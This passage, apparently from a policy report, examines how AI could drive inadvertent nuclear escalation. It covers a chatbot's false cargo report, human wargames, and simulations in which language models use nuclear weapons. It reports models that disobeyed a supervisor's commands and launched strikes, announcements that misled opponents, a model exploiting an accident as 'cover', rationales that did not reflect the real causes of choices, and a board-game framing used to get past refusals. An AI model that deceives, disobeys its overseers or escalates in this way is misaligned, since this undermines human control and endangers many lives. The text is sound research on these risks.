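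The closest precedent is from 1993, when the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which spent weeks waiting at sea. Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, then searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but neither side fired. The incident shows that China can tolerate a false accusation of this kind, but its navy was far weaker then and it had agreed to the inspection. It presumably would not have agreed to an armed boarding in 2026.

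The false report would also have made it harder for the commanders to predict Beijing's response. If they expected to find nuclear parts, they could expect China to be embarrassed and perhaps to keep quiet. If the troops instead found ordinary cargo, China would have had good reason to complain and to suspect that the Americans had invented the charge. The boarding would have counted as inadvertent escalation if the false report had kept the commanders from seeing how provocative it would look, but they have not said publicly what they expected.

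A war between the two countries still seems unlikely. Boarding a merchant ship would not have threatened China's nuclear missiles or its warning systems, so Beijing would not have had to fear losing them by waiting. Posen's theory depends mainly on that fear. Chinese leaders could have protested, sent warships to escort other vessels or held an American ship in return, all of which would have left time for talks. Deaths on board would have made restraint harder. A serious diplomatic incident, which The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause, was more likely than a war.

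### Did the human check work?

The Maritime Executive concludes that the mistake was "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught it in time. There is a fair case for this view, since some first reports will be wrong. People went back to the underlying intelligence, saw that it did not support the report and stopped the operation before anyone touched the ship. Like Petrov in 1983, they did not treat an alarming message as conclusive.

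But the check came very late. The analyst had missed the mistake, and so had everyone who acted on the report while troops and aircraft got ready. A cargo ship covers perhaps 600 kilometres in a day, so the officers probably had hours, and possibly days, to ask where the finding came from. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, argues that strategic stability may depend on people's understanding keeping up with warnings. Here it fell behind even though the ship was slow, because the military began to act on the report before anyone had examined the evidence for it.

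The public accounts don't explain why officials rechecked the intelligence. Perhaps a rule required a second look before any boarding of a Chinese ship, or one officer was uneasy about the report. A rule would probably prompt the same check next time, but a check that depended on one officer might not happen if that officer were away. One success doesn't establish how reliable the check is, because a procedure that catches nearly every bad report is only about twice as likely to catch a given one as a procedure that catches half.

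Other mistakes may not have been caught. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but the public accounts do not describe them. The plan to board a Chinese ship was unusual enough to attract senior people's attention. If a chatbot had made a mistake about a warehouse in Iran, the warehouse would have been one of hundreds of targets that day, and a missile strike might have destroyed any evidence that the report was wrong.

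The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, but different commands use different tools and safety procedures, and Schuler says there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. A label saying that AI helped to write a report would be easy to add, but it would soon lose much of its value, because the Pentagon wants to give these models to three million people and most reports may eventually carry the label. It would be more useful to cite the source document for each important claim and note whether a person had read it. A second analyst could then read the manifest and the intercepts without seeing the first analyst's conclusion. This would take longer than asking the chatbot again, but the second opinion would be much more independent of the first.

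## What people do with fast and opaque systems: wargames and survey experiments

The officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 believed a chatbot's mistake until just before the operation, but one incident can't show how often people trust a machine too much. Researchers have studied this by putting people in invented crises and changing one detail at a time. None of the experiments below follows the whole path from a conventional war to a nuclear one, so each provides evidence about only one or two links in the causal chain that Posen and Johnson describe.

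### Autonomous weapons and drones

In a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia, both the American and the Chinese side had weapons that could act without a human order. Players chose how much freedom to give these systems, and some increased it to show their resolve. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The game tested the part of the argument about commanders having too little time. Because it was a single exploratory game, and no second group faced the same crisis with ordinary weapons, it is better evidence that fast systems can cause escalation than of how often they would.

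Setting a weapon to fire automatically may deter an enemy who notices, because nobody will hesitate before it fires. It also means that nobody can hold fire when the target is a stray aircraft. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially attempts to calm a conflict. Current AI models interpret messages far better than the systems of 2020 did, but a weapon that reacts in seconds leaves little time to send a signal.

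Using uncrewed weapons can also reduce escalation, apparently because their loss is easier to tolerate. The American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security professionals in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But drones also make attacks easier to order. In May 2025, they gave India and Pakistan a way to keep hitting each other without risking pilots.

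### Trust and distrust of machine advice

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

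People with the least experience of AI were slightly too distrustful of it, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people confident before they have learned where the technology fails. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly, so the highest experience scores probably reflect contact with AI more than expertise.

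In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

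Training may explain part of the gap, but skill may too. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The 18 and 8 per cent figures are adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also took part three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

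Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets' figure comes from 229 rejections in 516 trials. That total matches the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, and only about half of that advice should have been correct. This would mean that the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. Since they were good at the task, in most of these cases they probably just kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

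Other research helps show when people rely too much on machines and when they distrust them. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that time pressure and low self-confidence also increase reliance on machines. People are more likely to distrust a machine when they are sure of their own judgement, when the stakes are high, or after it has visibly failed. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner but the crew rejected the identification, so a rule that always favoured the human over the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

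These experiments test the step toward inadvertent escalation in which commanders act on information from a system whose errors they cannot explain. But to measure automation bias fairly, Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds in which participants could check the answer against the picture. A commander with a merged intelligence report may have nothing comparable to check. The cadets' results are therefore encouraging about officers who have independent evidence, but less informative about those who don't.

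### Too much information

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that accurate information can also lead to bad decisions, and that AI can send leaders warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can digest them. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official suspects preparation for an attack. If the official is wrong, the mistake is about why the launchers are moving, which a better sensor cannot determine.

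Slovic and Lin's other concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, without further American deaths. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent in a separate group told that it would kill 2 million.

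The participants then saw both nuclear options side by side. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for either strike rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller one. Killing 100,000 people seemed more acceptable when the alternative was killing 2 million. This could matter for decision-support systems that draft lists of options, because a list can influence a choice even if every fact in it is correct. But part of the change may have come from asking people to reconsider, and the experiment did not include AI, an overwhelming number of reports or an enemy with nuclear weapons. Its results support the argument about numbing much more directly than the argument about overload.

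By contrast, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to defer to AI on a nuclear launch. This is plausible when AI explicitly recommends a launch, but it answers Slovic and Lin less well, because a president who would ignore such a recommendation might still rely on a briefing that AI had helped to write. That confidence could also do harm if it led a president to dismiss an AI system's correct finding that an alarm was false.

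### A secret weakness in nuclear command

Johnson's account suggests that a government could fire first if it learned that an enemy could cut off its nuclear forces, because it would fear losing them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues that included the Naval War College, Harvard and universities abroad. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose neighbour, an equally strong nuclear power, had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

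The researchers randomly gave some teams a secret cyberweapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Other teams learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The rest had both the weapon and this weakness, or neither. The descriptions of the weapon and the weakness used almost identical wording, and both said that the attack would probably work for an unknown length of time.

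| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, second scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, or about ten teams at most, and all of them had the cyberweapon. If half the teams had the weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all ten attacks came from that half would be about one in a thousand. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent depends on only a few teams and could easily be due to chance.

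The cyberweapon also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty would have used only cyberattacks, and 19 would have combined them with other attacks, such as air strikes. Only four planned to do so without a cyberweapon. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had not received a cyberweapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Some teams thought a cyberattack was less likely to cause escalation because it was covert. No team played the other state, which might have disagreed.

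These results support Posen's concern about offensive plans more than Johnson's concern about fear. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. One worried that the enemy might have compromised the command network. The weakness differed from the danger Posen described, though, because a team that doubted its launch orders would get through also had reason to doubt that it could strike first. In Posen's northern war, Moscow's remaining submarines would still have worked, but their number would have been falling. The game therefore only partly tests whether leaders would decide that waiting is more dangerous than firing.

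Fear did create another kind of risk, because many teams planned to protect their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders or a computer launch nuclear weapons. One team authorised local commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. In a real crisis, an enemy could have set off a nuclear war with a cyberattack that it thought was a mild alternative to bombing. This would be inadvertent escalation by the attacker, made possible by the defender's attempt to keep its weapons usable.

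Although the cyberweapon in the game was not AI, software said to find every mobile launcher would offer a similar advantage. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with more links and fewer central points, so that an attacker cannot be confident of disabling them. This may create a different risk, because Schneider (2026) argues that centralised networks encourage deliberate attacks, but complexity and entanglement make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. Extra links would help most if they made the network harder to disable without making it harder for its operators to understand.

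### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued that states could use the danger of losing control to influence each other. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose a government considers nuclear war 100 times as bad as giving up a province. It would then do better to give up the province than to accept a risk of nuclear war above 1 per cent. An enemy could create such a risk by putting missiles on alert, without having to convince anyone that it would choose a suicidal war. But the enemy would run the same risk, so the tactic depends on the other side backing down first.

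Schelling's argument suggests that the fog of war can restrain governments as well as push them towards escalation. If neither side is sure it could control a fight, both have a reason to avoid one. Opaque AI might strengthen this effect by making a fight harder to control.

An automated launch system would be an extreme version of the tactic. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated one, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (*War on the Rocks*, August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could use a similar system to protect a conquest, because the prospect of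 the country's destruction would not stop a computer from launching.

In *Delegating Destruction*, a study published in January, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, humans kept control of the decision to launch the nuclear attack. In the other, an AI system would launch it automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

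The first experiment, with 800 members of the public in 2023, gave the clearest result. On average, participants put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Participants also thought a nuclear accident was more likely. But between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported military action despite the threat.

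A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it did not make them significantly less willing to act. In a third experiment, 117 members of Parliament were about nine points less likely to support military action against the automated threat, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions.

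The August article describes automated threats as more credible and more effective, but the results of the three experiments are more complicated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have seen the system as an easier excuse for backing down. The first explanation fits Schelling's theory. But each MP read both versions, so some may have noticed what the researchers were comparing.

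Participants in the experiments were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would struggle to confirm this, since Putin could announce an automated system and keep a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a partly believed claim could make a threat more credible. If the claim were true, there would be no one like Petrov to question a false alarm, which could start a nuclear war even if NATO's leaders showed restraint.

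The results suggest that the effect of uncertainty depends on what people are uncertain about. Players who doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work became more careful, and so did some of the MPs facing a machine they could not bargain with. But most teams with a cyberweapon used it even though they did not know how long it would work. A military with a new AI targeting system may likewise pay more attention to the advantage it promises than to warnings about its reliability. None of these participants believed that enemy missiles were minutes away, which is when uncertainty is most likely to push leaders towards firing first.

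### What games can reveal about real leaders

*Evidence of the unthinkable*, an article on nuclear wargames, quotes the British official Michael Quinlan's remark that no evidence exists from after 1945 about how events would unfold once a country used nuclear weapons. Games can supply some evidence, but it is easy to misread. Although 9 per cent of teams launched nuclear attacks, a similar real crisis would not necessarily have a 9 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, because the designers chose how frightening to make the scenario. The difference between teams with and without the cyberweapon is more informative because teams received it at random.

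The players were a varied group. Most described themselves as senior professionals, but only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. They had about three hours, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. They also had to agree on a plan, and one player, acting as head of government, complained of being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and officials have much less power to stop one than that player's teammates had.

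The difference may be larger in dictatorships. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of newer nuclear powers face few limits from institutions or public opinion. Their personal biases therefore have more influence on decisions. One such bias is the illusion of validity, in which people are too confident in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together. AI that combines many reports into a single clear account could strengthen this illusion.

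Survey experiments on the public are a reasonable first test of how officials might react. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments which found that elites generally responded as the public did. But other studies have found that the two groups differ widely in their support for using nuclear weapons, and the MPs' answers about automated threats differed from the public's. Sampling experts also does not replace studying decisions over time. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts for a wargame, mainly to compare their choices with those of language models.

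The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for many more experimental wargames on how AI affects people making decisions under pressure. The most useful would pit two live teams against each other, each with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. One team would carry out conventional attacks, and the other would have to judge before a deadline whether those attacks were the start of a disarming strike. None of the experiments described here tested that judgment, and Posen's theory depends on it more than on any other.

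## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can measure how often a language model escalates by having it play the same crisis hundreds of times, which no human team could do. The rate depends heavily on the test. In 2026, GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers in one experiment and in more than 90 per cent in another.

### The first simulations

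In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one language model run eight invented nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

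All five models escalated at first, even in the calm scenario, and built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in one or two actions per thousand. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

*Human vs. Machine* ran the same crisis wargame with 48 teams of national security experts and with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new American AI weapon misfires and causes casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the briefing included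 the president's orders, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation third. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their actions.

All of these models are obsolete, so their rates of nuclear use are a poor guide to those of current models. Later researchers have kept using the simulation designs.

### Nuclear crises between stronger models

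*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. These models were far more capable than those of 2024, though newer versions have since replaced them too. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see what the other was choosing. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

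Payne counted battlefield nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The count seems to include every option ranked at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the higher options are only threats. It is also a share of games, and each game could contain dozens of choices. A table in the study lists 28 choices at this level before the last turn of a game, out of roughly 650 choices altogether. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

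No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear use made the other side back down in only four of the 28 cases where a model chose it.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and the other two wars resulted from a rule that Payne added to imitate the fog of war. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something up to three steps more extreme, and only that side would know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of battlefield strikes in another, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games ended immediately afterwards, so nobody could see how the models would have responded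 to the accident.

After a smaller accident, a model had time to explain in its public statement that it had not meant to escalate. In some games, the models instead looked for ways to take advantage of the accident. Claude wrote that its rival's ignorance of one accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

The announcements were often misleading. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at the lowest levels of conflict, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had said they would. Opponents failed to adjust, although their prompts listed Claude's recent announcements next to its actions. GPT-5.2, by contrast, was so predictably restrained in games without a deadline that opponents took advantage of it.

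GPT-5.2 appeared to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If those six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, there would have been a 3 per cent chance of all six coming in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

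The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, so they don't clearly show that time pressure causes escalation. In one, the model was told that the enemy might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In Posen's theory, leaders have to judge for themselves whether waiting is more dangerous than firing, but this prompt supplied the answer. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The deadlines also limited the number of turns remaining, but a model had as long to think on the last turn as on the first. This is closer to the position of a losing army running out of chances than to that of a president with 25 minutes to check a missile warning.

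### How the test shapes the result

In Payne's game, the side that escalates further on a turn gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins, so the rules tend to make the more restrained side lose. The models did not see the numbers assigned to the options on their menu, but they saw the territory change and could learn that escalating gained it. Payne did not have people play the same game, so it is hard to tell how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the rules.

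Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, went further and built a game in which a nuclear launch always wins. Nine models advised a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt described the country's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians. Some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, had refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. GPT-5.2 and three other models then launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every version. They may simply have been trying to win the game, just as people who would never start a war will try to conquer the world in a board game.

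*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to real countries, with no game to win. Two specialists in international security wrote its 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that could escalate. In those crises, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. Each recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

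GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of answers |

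A long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, which could explain part of the gap between the first row and the middle two, but not the gap between the first row and the last, since both of those tests asked for a single decision. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use depends so much on what it is asked to do that no single figure can describe how readily it would use nuclear weapons.

The answer options can also make a model look more hostile than it is. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" added. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

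Answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same. For 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model gave the same answer all five times. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found similar instability when older models answered in their own words, so the multiple-choice format is not the only cause.

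The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. Of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier test of foreign-policy advice, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that older models often gave the United States and Britain more aggressive advice than Russia and China. The two tests used different models and asked about different kinds of escalation, so neither shows a lasting preference for one country.

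Changing the language had an even larger effect on some models. In a version of Touchent's game in which the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time when the prompt was in English and never when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the rise from 12 launches to 28 is much too large to be chance.

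### Instructions that reduce escalation

Users can use this sensitivity to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' calm-world simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They scored every action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack and compared the average scores.

One remedy was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average score by 38 per cent, and reducing it almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Having the model write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted response cut the score by 28 per cent, while giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation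 cut the score by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model, with ten runs per remedy, which is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, and GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games suggest that restraint can invite attack. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

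Adding a sentence that makes a model recommend less escalation helps only if the person writing the prompt includes it. An officer who already fears an attack may write a prompt that makes the model recommend more. When Jensen and colleagues added to the prompt that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use four to eight percentage points more often.

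### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The models in these studies usually gave a reason for each choice, but that reason may not have determined the choice. The arms control questions of Jensen and colleagues each had two options in random order, and Llama 4 Maverick picked the second 65 per cent of the time. It would have done this if it had judged about 70 per cent of the questions on their content and picked the second option in the rest regardless of content. Every answer came with a short rationale, but an argument about the merits of a treaty cannot fully explain a choice that depended on the order of the options.

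Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action, so that the reasoning could influence the choice. Sometimes it seems to have done so. Claude wrote that it wanted to threaten an attack on cities without carrying one out, and it never went beyond such threats. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often recognised that its restraint was failing and then chose restraint again.

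In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 English runs where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Moral considerations may have restrained the model, or something else may have produced both the restraint and the moral language. Touchent says the experiment cannot establish which caused which.

The reason a model gives for its advice may not be what caused the advice. Suppose a model recommends putting nuclear forces on alert and cites a satellite picture of enemy launchers on the move. An officer confirms that the picture is genuine and passes on the recommendation. If the alarmed wording of the officer's question prompted the advice, checking the picture did not test the recommendation. A better test would be to remove the picture and ask again several times. If the model still recommends an alert, the picture was probably not the deciding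 reason.

Payne notes that human advisers also invent reasons for decisions they have already made. With a model, however, staff can repeat the decision 30 times with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, though this is easier before a crisis than during one. When there is no time for it, officers can still judge the model's argument on its merits, provided they do not treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

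### Would a government let a model decide?

An AI Frontiers article objects that simulations like Payne's test a situation that will not arise, because no government will let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. An enemy could manipulate the model's inputs, and dictators are especially unwilling to share power. Armed forces also need AI less in a nuclear war, where most targets are large and chosen in advance, than in a fast conventional one. The article adds that none of the Chinese military's AI requests that Probasco and colleagues studied concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a government is unlikely to publicize such a request, but the other arguments are persuasive about the decision to launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to give language models this decision.

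A common argument is that a model can influence a decision without making it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how AI could help at each stage of military planning, from analysing the mission to drafting and comparing the options. A commander who chooses from the resulting list makes the final decision but may never see the options that the software left out. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people who come to rely on such advice could follow it with little thought, so that the model in effect makes the decision.

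When a model serves as an adviser, its rate of nuclear threats matters more than its rate of nuclear use. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when staff describe a certain crisis, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, while one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The officer can then forward it to a superior with a well-written justification and leave out the other four answers.

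A model can also mislead without recommending anything. The chatbot behind the false report on a Chinese ship, for instance, only described the cargo. AI Frontiers acknowledges this kind of danger and lists misperception among the ways AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war.

Keeping the final decision with a person also depends on the software following orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises 2025 simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. The result is more relevant to AI agents that operate conventional weapons or networks than to nuclear launch systems, which no government is known to have connected to a language model.

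None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changed leaders' decisions, so the size of its influence is unknown. They also provide little evidence about the conventional attacks that matter most in Posen's theory. Jensen and colleagues' menu has a single option for using conventional force, whatever the target. A model could therefore avoid every nuclear option and still recommend bombing a radar the enemy relies on to warn of a nuclear attack.

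## Pledges of human control and the difficulty of checking them

Nuclear states' promises about AI mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that took the earlier step of bombing an enemy's warning radar on a language model's advice would not break any of them. In the best known promise, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it a valuable first step.

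### What the nuclear states have promised

Since 2012 the Pentagon has described a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person to select and authorise each target. A person who can only stop the weapon is "on the loop". A Patriot operator is in the loop in the system's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. Nuclear states have not agreed on equivalent terms for the many steps between a satellite image and a launch order. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by "human control" or what position each of them takes. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

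| Promise | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how much a person must check |
| Britain, defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Warning and intelligence analysis |
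| China, white paper, 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Which systems are relevant, and software that is not a weapon |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | What machines may do before a person decides |
| India, statement in Geneva, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The information behind the decisions |
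| Pakistan, submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The information behind the decisions |

Of the promises in the table, only China's is worded broadly enough to cover conventional weapons, and it does not specify how much a person must check before a strike. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that the main international efforts also fail to adequately address decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, although both create new routes to nuclear escalation.

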